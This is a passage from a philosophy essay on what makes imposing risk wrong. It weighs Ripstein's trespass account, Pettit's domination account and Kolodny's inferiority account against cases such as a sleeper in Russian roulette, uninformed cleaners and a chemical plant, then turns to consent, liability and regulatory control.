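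This makes the idea of harmless trespass difficult to extend to risk. If someone imposes a risk on you by using something of yours, trespass explains your complaint, but you would have had that complaint without the risk. It is hard to see how he trespasses if he uses nothing of yours.

A defender could try widening the idea of use to include cases without contact. The friend needs the sleeper for his game, since firing at a pillow wouldn't be Russian roulette, so perhaps he uses the sleeper for his own ends even if he never touches him. But people often use one another's things from a distance. A sailor who steers by the lamp in your window uses it for his own ends without asking, and he does you no wrong. The friend's use of the sleeper is obviously different, but mainly because the sleeper might be shot.

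Alternatively, the defender could drop the appeal to use and say that each person is entitled to decide which dangers their body faces. One way to develop this idea is Oberdiek's view that people who impose risks presume an authority they don't have. This may be right, but it is a further claim about what belongs to us, and someone could accept everything Ripstein says about beds without accepting it.

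### Ripstein on danger that injures nobody

Ripstein's treatment of carelessness does little to support the extension. According to his law faculty's description, *Private Wrongs* holds that negligence *injures* others by imposing risks on them in ways inconsistent with their independence. Someone who wants to extend the argument could say that a dangerous enough risk is inconsistent with the victim's independence before anyone gets hurt. But negligence is one of Ripstein's wrongs of damage, so it is incomplete until there is some damage. Under the distinction in *Force and Freedom*, a car that narrowly misses you briefly changes the world around you but leaves your means as they were.

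In *Closing the Gap*, Ripstein (2008) explains why he thinks completed wrongs come first. He discusses legal luck, the puzzle of why a careless driver who hits someone owes damages when an equally careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing. This difference would look arbitrary if the law were trying to measure how badly each driver had behaved. Ripstein answers that tort law doesn't aim to measure this, so it doesn't need to show that one driver is a worse person than the other.

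Ripstein supports this with an analogy to perception. Someone who says that a tower looks red is holding back from saying that it is red, so we understand the cautious statement through the bolder one. Ripstein thinks philosophers who doubt that we know anything about the world often get this backwards, by starting from how things look and asking how we could ever get from there to how things are. In the same way, he thinks, we understand trying through succeeding, and carelessness through the injury that would make it a completed wrong. This resembles the old legal maxim that "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do."

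This brings Ripstein close to Maheshwari, since both explain what is wrong with risking an injury by starting from what is wrong with causing one. But Maheshwari concludes that the risky act is wrong even when no one is injured, whereas Ripstein concludes that the near miss gives the careful driver nothing to sue for.

He doesn't think the law must ignore people who injure nobody. *Closing the Gap* argues that the state may punish failed attempts, although it treats them as derivative, and punishing the drunk driver may be even easier to justify. *Force and Freedom* argues that the state has to provide public roads, because people surrounded by private land would otherwise need their neighbours' permission to go anywhere. The state can presumably set conditions for using those roads, including sobriety. But then the driver has breached a duty he owes to the public as a whole, which isn't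 the same as wronging the woman he nearly hit.

Ripstein also limits his conclusions to the law. He suspects that there are several kinds of moral misconduct, and he allows that people sometimes have reason to reproach themselves regardless of what happens. So he could agree that the drunk driver should be ashamed, and perhaps that he owes the careful driver an apology, though he hasn't argued from the nap to that conclusion.

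Other writers have tried to find a place for pure risk in tort law. McCarthy, who thinks that imposing any risk infringes people's rights, suggests that we can interpret our practices of compensation as holding people liable for imposing risk. Ripstein and Stephen Perry criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta argue in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005) that these objections don't defeat McCarthy's theory. If they are right, the law may allow more room for complaints about risk than Ripstein believes. But McCarthy's theory begins with a right against risk, so it offers an alternative to the argument from trespass rather than a way to repair it.

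### Whose decision it was

The nap is a clear case because everyone knows whose bed it is, but with risk it is hard to tell what is yours to decide.

In *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein explains trespass as a violation of the owner's right, but Kornhauser points out that the rules about trespass help to determine what that right is. The surveyor in North Carolina was a trespasser because the law let owners keep people off unfenced land. In Scotland, a 2003 statute lets people walk responsibly across most of the countryside without asking. Someone who walks across a Scottish hill therefore usually decides nothing that was the landowner's to decide, even if he does everything the surveyor did except the measuring. Likewise, before we can say that a driver has decided something that was yours to decide, we need to know which risks you have authority over, and we can't learn that by thinking about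 trespass.

Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, asks what justifies giving people this sort of authority. Ripstein used to call it sovereignty and calls it authority in *Private Wrongs*, but Gardner thinks both words raise the same question. Ripstein thinks that what you say about your body and property goes simply because you say it. On Raz's view, by contrast, the normal reason to obey an authority is that it helps you do what you already had good reason to do, as a good doctor's orders might. But when you tell a stranger to stay off your bed, you aren't helping him discover what he should have done anyway.

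Gardner agrees that an owner's foolish decisions can bind other people. If she fills her beautiful garden with junk, nobody else may clear it. But he thinks we still have to justify the system that gives her this power, and he can't find a justification in the book. He suggests instead that private property is rather like democracy. Owners and voters both make plenty of foolish decisions, but the alternatives may produce even more. He doesn't think we can do much better by appealing to the value of freedom, because the owner's authority over the garden gives her more freedom and everyone else less.

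This objection is stronger against authority over risks than against authority over beds. Your right to keep people out of your bed restricts them very little, since they can sleep somewhere else. A right to forbid every risk to yourself would let you stop your neighbours from driving or making toast, and they could do the same to you. If Gardner is correct, a right over risks needs its own justification, which would probably support authority only over risks that are unusually large or pointless. The risk in the friend's game is both, so the sleeper could still complain. Gardner cautions that rights over the body are not property rights and that each needs a separate discussion, so his remarks about gardens don't settle the matter.

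Ripstein can reasonably answer that each person's independence has to be compatible with everybody else's, so nobody can veto other people's ordinary driving, though they might have a claim that others drive with care. That would separate the sober driver from the drunk one. But we would then have to work out how much risk people may fairly impose on each other before we could say which decisions were yours. The claim that the drunk driver decided something that was yours to decide would be a result of that reasoning, so it couldn't also be the reason his driving was wrong.

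### Consent, and people who can't decide

Tadros (2011) argues that any sound principle about what to criminalise must draw on both harm and sovereignty, as independent ideas. Harm alone isn't enough, because it can't explain why the law may protect people from being stopped when they want to sacrifice themselves. Suppose a woman wants to run into a burning house to save a stranger, and I lock her in my car until it is too late. I have probably left her better off, but I had no right to stop her. Sovereignty alone isn't enough either, because the law could then protect people from harm only where their sovereignty was interfered with. Tadros finds this unattractive even for people who can run their own lives, and especially for people who can't.

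Babies are the obvious difficulty for the extension. If the friend plays Russian roulette on a baby, he doesn't overrule any decision that the baby could have made. It would be odd if the main complaint were the parents', even if the decision belonged to them. And he destroys the baby's powers, or at least the powers it would have had, only if he kills it.

Tadros also doubts whether sovereignty can cover everyone who is unconscious. He reports Ripstein's view that touching an unconscious person co-opts her powers, and finds it odd because a person in a coma surely lacks the power to do anything. This objection is weaker for a sleeper, who will use his body again when he wakes. His body remains his in the meantime, just as the bed in Ripstein's example remained the owner's while the owner wasn't using it. A person who will never wake up is a harder case, and most people would think it wrong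 to play Russian roulette on her as well.

*Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter of the Cambridge book *Enforcing Morality*, reaches a conclusion like Tadros's. It argues that the harm principle and the sovereignty principle complement each other and that neither has priority. It also discusses the maxim that a person is not harmed or wronged by anything they consent to, and finds that difficulties with this maxim reveal some limits to the sovereignty principle.

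Consent is a useful test of how much of a complaint sovereignty explains. If you had told the napper that he could use your bed, you would have nothing to complain about. If the sleeper had agreed beforehand that his friend could play Russian roulette on him, he could no longer say that his friend had decided for him. But hardly anyone would think that this made it permissible for the friend to do it, and many would say that the friend wronged the sleeper by acting on his consent. By contrast, if a mountain guide takes a client up a dangerous ridge that she chose knowing the risks, her agreement seems to answer most of what she could have said against him. So sovereignty may explain much of the complaint when a sensible person might accept the risk, and much less of it when a sensible person would not.

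### The sleeper's two complaints

Pettit and Ripstein both object to one person's being another's master, but their arguments differ. Suppose a landlord has a key to his tenant's flat but never uses it. The law forbids him to enter without her permission, but the police never enforce this, and she can't afford to move. On Pettit's theory, she has a complaint because her privacy depends on his goodwill. On Ripstein's, the landlord hasn't wronged her, because he hasn't used or damaged anything of hers.

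Now suppose that the napper sleeps in a house in a well-policed town, is too frightened ever to do it again, and has no other power over the owner. Ripstein thinks that he wrongs her even though she loses nothing. Pettit, who thinks that people can object to being under someone's power even if it is never used, could say that the napper briefly removed her option of coming home to an empty bed. But this seems a roundabout way to object to a stranger sleeping in it.

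The sleeper can appeal to both theories. But while the revolver stays in the drawer, only Pettit's gives him a complaint, which is that he is safe only because his friend chooses to leave it there. Although some people will side with Ripstein because the friend hasn't done anything, it is hard to believe that unused power never matters. In a footnote about a different theory of criminal law, Tadros asks whether we would have to legalise the possession of nuclear weapons by people who had them fully under control.

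Ripstein's argument explains better than Pettit's why the sleeper can object to what his friend did on the night he came into the bedroom and took aim, and not only to the power the friend has every night. The friend used him in a game without asking him. This complaint doesn't depend on how long the friend's power lasted or whether he could expect to go unpunished. It would hold even if the revolver turned out to be empty, a case that causes trouble for Pettit.

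Neither complaint varies much with the odds of death. Suppose the friend comes back the next night with three bullets in the revolver instead of one. He has the same power over the sleeper as before, and he again uses him for the game without permission. Most people would think the second night was much worse, and the natural explanation is that the friend was three times as likely to kill the sleeper.

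## Inferior standing as a rival account of the complaint

Pettit and Ripstein disagree about when one person becomes another's master, but both think the trouble with masters is that they decide things other people should decide for themselves. Kolodny thinks people resent masters for a different reason. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He calls this position subordination, or inferiority, and takes slavery and caste as its extreme cases. He accepts that exposure to another's will may be objectionable in itself, but thinks it matters much more when the other person is a superior.

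Kolodny's best evidence is caste. A slave has a master who can interfere with him, so Pettit and Kolodny can both explain what is wrong, but someone at the bottom of a caste system may have no particular master. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, adapts an example of Gädeke's about taxi drivers who ignore black customers. In his version there are no taxis, but drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers. Many people stop for white hitchhikers, but out of prejudice nobody stops for black ones. Kolodny thinks a driver who goes past hasn't interfered with anyone's choice, since a lift is only a favour. Yet the black hitchhikers can clearly complain that everybody treats them as lower than the white ones. Pettit can accept this, because he thinks domination and subordination are separate complaints, but he rejects Kolodny's further claim that republicans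 have been misdescribing subordination all along.

### Power over, power compared with, and regard

Kolodny thinks one person can be subordinate to another in three ways. The first is that the other has more power over her than she has over him, as a supervisor has over the cleaner whose floors he assigns. The second is that he has more power than she does over everyone else. If an engineer can get the ventilation repaired within a day by emailing and a cleaner's emails go unanswered, he has more power than she does, even if he can't do anything to her. The third is that people hold her in lower regard for no good reason. By regard Kolodny means the responses a person gets from others, such as "respect, courtesy, and a willingness to serve interests" (quoted in Wilson's 2024 review of *The Pecking Order*). Kolodny treats authority, the ability to give orders that people generally obey, much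 as he treats power.

Such inequalities are common, and Kolodny objects only to those that nothing tempers. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, illustrates some of Kolodny's tempering factors. A flight attendant can give passengers orders only on the plane, and a teacher can give students orders only about certain things. Brevity also tempers an inequality, so a seller may push up the price on one market day and a buyer may push it down on the next without either becoming the other's inferior. It also helps if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two are equals in some other relationship, like sisters who co-own a shop and take turns managing it.

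The power of bosses and officials is harder to excuse, because it lasts and people can't easily escape it. In a draft paper, *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny argues that an official need not be anyone's superior if the power belongs to the office. The office must serve reasons that don't depend on the official's own interests and attachments, and the official must use no more discretion than those reasons require. A safety inspector who closes dangerous buildings can satisfy both conditions, but he doesn't if he lets his cousin's dangerous building stay open. For the state, *The Pecking Order* adds the condition of equal influence, which requires that everyone subject to a power have the same opportunity to influence how officials use it.

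### People whose safety counts for less

Kolodny doesn't think a complaint about dangerous work is usually a complaint about hierarchy. Self-employed window cleaners may all work without harnesses because competitors would undercut anyone who bought one. They have no boss, but they object to the danger for the same reason as employees whose boss sends them up without harnesses. In both cases, someone could make the work safer at a reasonable cost. Kolodny's workplace paper calls this a claim to improvement. On this view, when Ms Carrion objected that she might have caught the virus, she wasn't yet objecting to being anyone's inferior.

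But the janitors also compared themselves with the office staff, whom Amazon had informed and protected, and Kolodny's account is more helpful here than Pettit's. A worker is in her employer's power whether or not he treats other people better, so Pettit's theory gives the comparison no special importance. In a closely similar case from Kolodny's workplace paper, two equally deserving workers want overtime, and their boss gives two hours to one and none to the other. The second worker has a complaint that he wouldn't have had if neither had received any. A warning about an infected room can be given to some workers and not others in the same way, but much more is at stake.

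Unequal exposure to danger need not involve unequal regard. When an infected room has to be cleaned, an employer who sends in trained cleaners with protective suits, and keeps the accountants out, needn't think any less of the cleaners. Regard can also be unequal where the danger is the same. Kolodny imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Black people have no less power under this law and are presumably no less safe, but it still gives them a lower status. Or suppose a company's managers buy the best masks for the engineers and the cheapest for the cleaners, because they don't think cleaners are worth the money, and the cheap masks work just as well. The cleaners are no less safe, but they have good reason to be angry about why they were given cheaper masks.

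This seems to me a genuine complaint about risk that the other two theories miss. But it can't be the cleaners' only complaint, because it would have disappeared if Amazon had kept its office staff uninformed as well, and that would hardly have reassured Ms Carrion.

Unequal power also helps explain complaints about dangers that nobody in particular controls. Decades of planning decisions may leave a poor district liable to flooding without giving anyone power over its residents. Icardi worries that Kolodny can't account for people who stand low in a hierarchy but have no identifiable superior, such as the unemployed. Kolodny answers a similar worry, about Gädeke's systemic domination, by saying that people can have less power than others even if nobody has power over them. On his view, if residents of the richer districts can get a flood wall built and residents of the poor one can't, the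 poorer residents have a complaint, whether or not anyone can be identified as dominating them.

### Whether the sleeper has to know

The sleeper fits Kolodny's view badly, though perhaps not for the reason Pettit gives. Pettit reads Kolodny as saying that subordination is "essentially subjective", and that unequal power becomes subordination only if the stronger person exercises or endorses it, or if the weaker person submits to it by feeling or acting afraid or grateful. Pettit adds that the weaker person must presumably notice when the stronger one exercises or endorses his power. The sleeper never noticed, so on this reading he wasn't subordinate to his friend.

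The passages Pettit quotes from *The Pecking Order* don't clearly support the addition. Someone endorses his power if, for instance, he welcomes it or wants others to think more highly of him because of it. He can do both while the weaker person is asleep. Only submission depends on what the weaker person thinks or does. Kolodny's workplace paper, which he wrote while the book was in progress, defines inferiority by greater power, authority or regard and doesn't require anyone to be aware of it. So the sleeper's ignorance probably doesn't matter, and it should be enough that his friend was using his power and enjoying it.

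A better reason for doubt is that the game lasted a few minutes and the two were otherwise equals. Kolodny says in the workplace paper that merely episodic dealings don't create relations of inferiority. In *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (2024), however, Adam Lovett (not Pettit's co-author Frank Lovett) argues that mugging, and coercion generally, is objectionable because it subordinates the victim. If so, a few minutes can be enough. But a mugger makes his victim hand over a wallet, whereas the friend doesn't make the sleeper do anything, so the argument would need extending to cover Russian roulette.

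Kolodny doesn't need to extend the inferiority account to the sleeper's case. He also recognises claims to improvement and claims against invasion, such as the claim that others not use your body without your consent. The friend put the sleeper's life at risk for fun, and either of these other kinds of claim could explain why that was wrong without reference to rank. The case is therefore not a counterexample to Kolodny's view, but it does suggest that inferiority isn't what the sleeper's complaint and the cleaners' complaint have in common.

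### Companies and the people who run them

Kolodny thinks that only individual human beings can be anyone's superiors or inferiors. In the workplace paper he asks what it would mean to be the equal or the inferior of Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter & Gamble. On this view, the villagers whose wells are near the solvent tanks can't be inferior to the company that owns the tanks. But he allows in a footnote that a person can be inferior to each member of a group because of the members' place in it, as when a family jointly owns a slave. So the villagers may well be inferior to the directors and managers who decide when to repair the tanks.

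This makes it harder for the villagers to object to the company's power. If one man owns the company and runs it as he pleases, they know whom to object to. But a large company may be run by several committees, none of whose members could change a decision alone, and its managers may act only within the limits of their offices. Suppose a safety director sets the level of danger by a published formula that gives the villagers' lives their full weight. She may not depart from it to suit herself, and the villagers have no say in it. On Pettit's theory, the company dominates them as long as it could scrap the formula at will. On Kolodny's, it is unclear whether anyone stands above them if everyone who could scrap the formula would be acting within a properly limited office. Kolodny could add that the villagers must have equal influence, but Pettit points out that he leaves open whether even the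 state must meet that requirement.

If the formula instead served only the shareholders, the director's power would lack the kind of justification that Kolodny demands.

A company can still wrong people by making them inferior. Kolodny's restriction is about who can stand above whom, and Icardi describes the claim as one against others' making a person "their or anyone else's" inferior. A company that buys good masks only for its engineers can wrong the cleaners by placing them beneath the engineers. Kolodny leaves out the complaint of people who all face the same danger from a company that ranks none of them below the others and whose staff never exceed the authority of their offices. Pettit thinks those people may still have a serious complaint, and many of them would agree.

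### A husband who regrets his power

Pettit's main objection is that goodwill could end subordination too easily. He returns to Torvald Helmer, whose society gives him control over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps even regretted his power, Pettit thinks Nora would no longer be subordinate. But Torvald would still dominate her, because he could interfere if he changed his mind. Pettit thinks Nora could also end her subordination by becoming defiant or indifferent. He draws the awkward conclusion that weaker people who go on submitting, such as the cleaner who laughs at her supervisor's jokes, are partly to blame for their own subordination.

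I think Kolodny can answer much of this. By Pettit's own account, exercising power, endorsing it and submitting to it are each enough for subordination, so neither spouse can end it alone. However much Torvald regrets his power, Nora is still subordinate if she worries about what he might do or feels grateful for his leniency. Defying him won't end her subordination if he uses that power. It also doesn't follow that she is to blame for submitting, since having a claim against other people doesn't give you a duty to protect yourself from them.

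Torvald's goodwill also doesn't change how other people treat the couple. Where the law puts husbands in charge, bankers and shopkeepers will still treat him as the head of the household. Nora will have less power over third parties than he has, and probably less of their regard.

The objection matters mainly because of what it implies about law. Pettit compares laws against domination to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in her blood. He thinks such laws are necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from domination by one another. They are neither necessary nor sufficient to end subordination, since decent behaviour might remove it without a law, and people might go on feeling superior or inferior after the law had changed. Kolodny still wants the state to protect wives and employees and to combat caste, so he and Pettit would support many of the same laws. They differ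 over whether legal protection is part of what people are entitled to or only the best way, in most places, of getting it. Pettit exaggerates the contrast a little, because he accepts elsewhere in the same paper that social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough, and a law that nobody enforces gives people little protection.

His objection works best if we imagine that Torvald regrets his power, Nora is neither anxious nor grateful, and everyone treats them as equals. Icardi discusses a similar case from Matthew Kramer, about a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community but doesn't want to, so he goes to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally say that the giant dominates the community. On Icardi's reading, Kolodny would deny that its members are the giant's inferiors.

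Unlike the gentle giant, the owner of Plant B, the safer chemical plant with no licence, can't retire to a hill and leave his power unused. As long as he runs the plant, he has to set the danger at some level, and choosing a low one is still a use of his power over the neighbours. This makes it easier for Kolodny to say that the owner stands above them, particularly as they can't easily move and nothing limits his discretion. The verdict is uncertain because *The Pecking Order*, in a sentence Icardi quotes, says that unequal power and authority without unequal regard "do not make for objectionable hierarchy". Taken literally, this excuses an owner who regards his neighbours as equals and whom everyone else regards as no better than they are. Icardi finds the role of regard in Kolodny's theory ambiguous, and the verdict on Plant B's owner depends on that role.

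### Verdicts on four cases

When two drunk drivers endanger each other, neither is inferior to the other, so neither has a complaint based on inferiority. MacRae's *Does domination require unequal power?* discusses a more extreme case, Andreas Schmidt's Wild West, where anyone can shoot anyone else dead and nobody will avenge or prosecute the killing. Wild West contains a great deal of domination if domination is unchecked power, but none if it is unjustly unequal power. The inhabitants obviously have a complaint, and Kolodny would have to say that it concerns their lack of safety, not their standing.

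The table assumes that the two drivers pass without touching and that Plant B puts nothing on its neighbours' land. "Trespass" refers to Ripstein's complaint that someone has used what is yours without permission. It could apply to the cleaners if hiding the infection invalidated their consent to the work, though this extends Ripstein's argument some way beyond the nap example. The entries show whether each account gives the person a complaint, not how likely anyone was to die.

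| Case | Domination | Trespass | Inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleeper | Yes for Pettit, while the friend can still decide whether to fire; probably no for Laborde, if the law is effective | Yes, because the friend uses him in a game, though the danger adds nothing to this complaint | Weak, because the episode is brief and they are otherwise equals |
| The cleaners | Yes, because they depend on employers who can hide the danger from them | Only if the concealment spoiled their consent | Yes, because others got warnings and protection that they did not |
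| Two drunk drivers | Yes for Maheshwari and Nyholm; probably no for Laborde, if the law is effective | No, because each uses only his own car and a public road | No, because neither ranks above the other |
| Plant B's owner, who keeps the danger low by choice | Yes, because nothing but his own will stops him from raising it | No, because he uses nothing that belongs to the neighbours | Yes if he enjoys his power or they feel they must humour him; otherwise uncertain |

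## What control and accountability would remove the complaint

The neighbours of Plant B object that its owner alone decides how much danger they face. He already exposes them to less danger than the licensed Plant A does, so asking him to be more careful would not address their complaint.

If he promises never to switch to the cheaper, riskier process and keeps his word, his neighbours are safer. On Pettit's view they are no freer, because he can still break the promise or take it back. A contract enforceable in court would be different, because the neighbours could hold him to it even if he changed his mind. Pettit makes the same point about governments. Kolodny lists conditions that officials should meet, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons. Pettit asks whether a constitution forces officials to meet these conditions or they merely choose to. If they merely choose to,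 citizens depend on officials continuing to make that choice.

### Asking everyone

The most direct remedy is to ask for the neighbours' consent. If the plant stays shut until a neighbour agrees, she controls the danger she faces. Maheshwari and Nyholm think people who take a risk on their own terms aren't dominated, even if the risk is as large as one that somebody else imposes. Asking for consent works well for a mountain guide with one client.

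Requiring everyone's consent works badly for a plant with 10,000 neighbours. Even if each neighbour is 99.9 per cent likely to agree, and they decide independently, the chance that everyone agrees is about 1 in 22,000. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that the same rule would produce a "society of stalemates", in which you could stop anyone from driving in your town and other people could stop you from heating your house with coal.

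Giving everyone a veto would also create the kind of power it is supposed to remove. If any resident can keep the town off the roads, everyone else's freedom to travel depends on his goodwill, and he can charge them for his permission. So republicans have their own reason to reject a rule that requires everyone's consent, apart from its inconvenience.

One could instead ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes how John Rawls and John Harsanyi each imagined people choosing a social order without knowing their position in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility across all the positions. Hansson doubts that people who use different rules for choosing under uncertainty would reach a consensus on risk. Even if they would,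 hypothetical consent gives nobody any control, since the owner of Plant B could work out what his neighbours would have agreed to without ever speaking to them.

### The exemption problem

Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Social life would be impossible if nothing ever overrode this right, so we need to know when something does. He calls this the exemption problem, and he reaches his answer by trying out a series of rules.

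One possible rule allows a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, no matter who receives them. That would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers who live far away. Requiring the benefit to go to the person who bears the risk would make the rule much too strict. Hansson gains nothing from most people's driving in Stockholm, so he could forbid it. Allowing people to exchange a risk for the same risk makes driving acceptable, because each driver benefits from a practice in which everyone may drive. But it doesn't cover someone who never buys from the factory near her home but does buy from one that endangers somebody else. Hansson therefore allows exchanges of different risks and benefits within a social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage.

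He then imagines a society with a protected upper class and a lower class that does all the dangerous work. If members of the lower class are slightly better off than they would be outside society, the system works to their advantage, but it is plainly unfair. So his final rule is that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an *equitable* social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. To satisfy this rule, a company has to show why a particular neighbour should bear the risk from its plant, even if the plant's total benefits exceed its total risks.

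Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. They state Hansson's rule without the word "equitable", but their condition isn't just another way of asking for fairness. Suppose the owner of Plant B keeps the danger tiny and shares his profits generously with his neighbours. Hansson's rule would probably permit this arrangement, but the added condition would not, because the owner could end it whenever he liked. It seems reasonable to reply that a system isn't equitable if one man runs it as he pleases, but then fairness includes some degree of control, and we still have to work out how much.

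### Leaving and being paid

A right to leave is most useful when the person who imposes the risk needs the people who bear it. Learners who can leave a swimming coach have some influence over him, because he loses their fees if he frightens them away. Plant B's owner doesn't need his neighbours, and he might be pleased if half of them moved away, since fewer people would be left to object. Leaving would protect those who left, but it wouldn't give the others any control.

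Danger also makes leaving more expensive. A neighbour who wants to sell her house because of the plant has to find a buyer who doesn't mind living near it. The plant's owner could solve that problem by offering to buy nearby houses at the price they would have fetched without the plant, but the neighbour would still need somewhere better to go. Pettit notices a similar limit on the right to leave a country. That right protects people from a state that would keep them in, but they then have to live under another state, and other states may refuse to admit them. A right to leave gives no protection against a danger that covers the whole planet.

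Money can make an arrangement fairer without changing who controls it. Ferretti suggests giving people new options to compensate for the freedom they lose. Maheshwari and Nyholm object that people may still be dominated after they are compensated. If Plant B's owner sends each neighbour £500 a year, he still decides how dangerous the plant will be. He also decides whether they get the money, so anyone who relies on it has another reason not to annoy him. If a court fixed the payment, he would no longer control the money, but he would still set the level of danger.

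Something similar seems to have been true in Groningen, in the Netherlands, where gas drilling exposed residents to earthquakes. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that the companies ignored residents' interests both in deciding whether to drill and in deciding how to compensate people. More generous payments would have dealt with only the second complaint. If the residents could have refused the money and stopped the drilling, they would have had much more control, but the companies would then have been buying their consent, and a single resident could have blocked the drilling by refusing to sell.

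### Damages that nobody could pay or collect

Liability is better than voluntary compensation because the owner doesn't get to choose whether to pay. The prospect of paying may also make him more careful beforehand. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which looks to older industries for lessons about AI, gives the example of a tugboat without a working radio receiver. In 1932 a court found this negligent, even though it was common practice, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. The paper also cites research showing that insurers and credit-rating agencies increasingly look at how well nuclear operators manage risk, not only whether they meet minimum legal standards.

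This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows beyond what the owner can pay. Suppose Plant B's cheaper process carries a 1-in-100 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 10,000 neighbours, and a court would award £2 million for each death, or £20 billion in total. An owner who could pay it all would expect to lose £200 million a year by switching, so he would profit only if the process saved more than that. But if the most he can lose is his £50 million company, his expected loss is only £500,000 a year. A process that saves £1 million a year would then be profitable, even though the law makes him fully liable.

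Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could refuse to cover the cheaper process. But insurers can't pay unlimited sums either. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. In the most extreme case, no one could enforce liability, because the accident would kill the potential plaintiffs, the judges and the defendants.

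Liability for harm also gives the neighbours nothing if the plant never explodes. That may be the right result in tort law, as Ripstein thinks, but it means a claim for damages can't remedy a complaint that doesn't depend on damage.

### Explaining a decision, paying for it and being stopped

People often use "accountability" for three things. Suppose Plant B's owner plans to switch to the cheaper process in March. The law might require him to publish his reasons. It might let a court fine him in December if the reasons turn out to be bad. Or it might forbid him to switch until a tribunal has heard any neighbour who objects.

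A duty to give reasons doesn't prevent much by itself, because the owner can write that the new process saves money and go ahead. But the neighbours will know what he is doing, which they need to know before they can challenge it. Some owners will also be too embarrassed to publish the truth. A fine gives him a stronger reason to hold back, though he can treat it as a business expense if it is smaller than the saving. In both cases he still decides whether to make the switch, and only the tribunal can prevent it after he has decided.

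Power dominates when its holder can use it with impunity and at will, and these differences match those two conditions. An owner who has to explain himself and pay fines no longer acts with impunity, but he can still act at will because he doesn't need anyone's approval first.

In Pettit's account, people share control. Citizens choose who governs them, and any of them can contest what the government does in the courts, in the media or in the streets. He doesn't give each person a veto or require every challenge to have a good chance of succeeding. But shared control has to affect what happens, so explanations alone can't be enough. Penalties sometimes can be, since he accepts that even the prospect of ostracism may restrain a powerful person well enough. Penalties are much less reliable when a harm would be too large to pay for or impossible to undo. In those cases, his theory seems to require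 that someone who answers to the people at risk be able to stop the decision beforehand.

If a tribunal can delay every change at Plant B, it can also delay the installation of a safer valve, leaving the neighbours in more danger while they wait. Probably only changes that could increase the risk should need its approval, although the owner and the neighbours may disagree about which changes those are.

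Contestation, the practical ability to challenge a decision and get it reviewed or overturned, also takes time and expertise. The residents of Chandler would have struggled to assess a self-driving car's software even if someone had invited them to a hearing. Legal limits reduce this burden. If a licence caps the danger, as Plant A's does, the neighbours don't need to argue about every part of the plant. But a cap covers only the dangers foreseen by the people who set it, and it is useless without inspection. Those people also have a good deal of power over the neighbours.

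### When the vote goes against you

Democratic control gives the public the power to impose risks, but most people who lose a vote haven't controlled the result in any ordinary sense. Suppose a town votes 9,000 to 1,000 to let a chemical plant open next to the homes of the 1,000 who voted against it. Each of them had a vote, but they will still have to live next to the plant.

Pettit illustrates what he calls the tough-luck test with a decision to build a prison in someone's backyard. That person isn't dominated if the system gives her good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and didn't require ill will or indifference from the authorities. She may still be angry and keep campaigning against the prison. She may even be right that some officials disliked her, as long as the system, working properly, would have reached the same decision without their dislike.

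This requires more than equal votes. Kolodny counts influence as equal when each person's vote would be equally likely to decide the outcome if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. He admits that a society could meet this standard even if a permanent minority lost every vote or politicians drew districts to suit themselves. The permanent minority has a better argument under Pettit's test, because people who lose every time have reason to suspect more than bad luck.

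The test is less helpful when earlier decisions explain the present one. Suppose the council puts a waste site in the poorest district because land is cheapest there. It would have done so even if it had liked the residents, so they seem to have had tough luck. But the land may be cheap because earlier councils put their waste there too. Residents can also lose fairly and still get far too much of the danger. Hansson's rule is a useful supplement here because it requires that the people who live beside the site get a fair share of the advantages as well as a fair chance to object.

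### The regulator as a new master

Suppose the state appoints an inspector who can order Plant B's owner to change anything. If she can also leave him alone whenever she likes, the neighbours depend on her goodwill as well as his. The owner may have a complaint too, since she could close his plant out of dislike. Pettit likewise says that lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

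He proposes restricting the state in several ways. General laws, applied equally to everyone by independent courts, stop officials from unfairly singling people out. Elections and contestation limit which general laws the state can impose. The inspector would have to apply the same rules to every plant, owners and neighbours would have a right of appeal, and a legislature could change the rules.

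This brings back Simpson and Kolodny's objection that a people able to control the state could also dominate any one citizen. In his latest reply, Pettit distinguishes a body that can make new plans, such as a local council, from a team that can only carry out plans it already has. Drivers prevent collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no plan for attacking cyclists together. Voters likewise have an established way to remove a government but none to persecute a neighbour. Kolodny answers that the people could simply stop checking the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit replies that having a plan for checking the state doesn't give them a plan for jointly ceasing to check it.

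This is convincing about deliberate persecution, but inspections in one district can lapse without any plan, just because voters elsewhere lose interest. Pettit can say that the state, not the people, dominates the district in this case. That protects his theory from the objection, but the residents still depend on whether other voters care about them.

### People across the border

Now suppose Plant B stands beside a river that marks a border, and half its neighbours live on the far side. They can't vote for the legislature that sets the cap, so if it decides against them, they can't regard the result as bad luck in a system they share.

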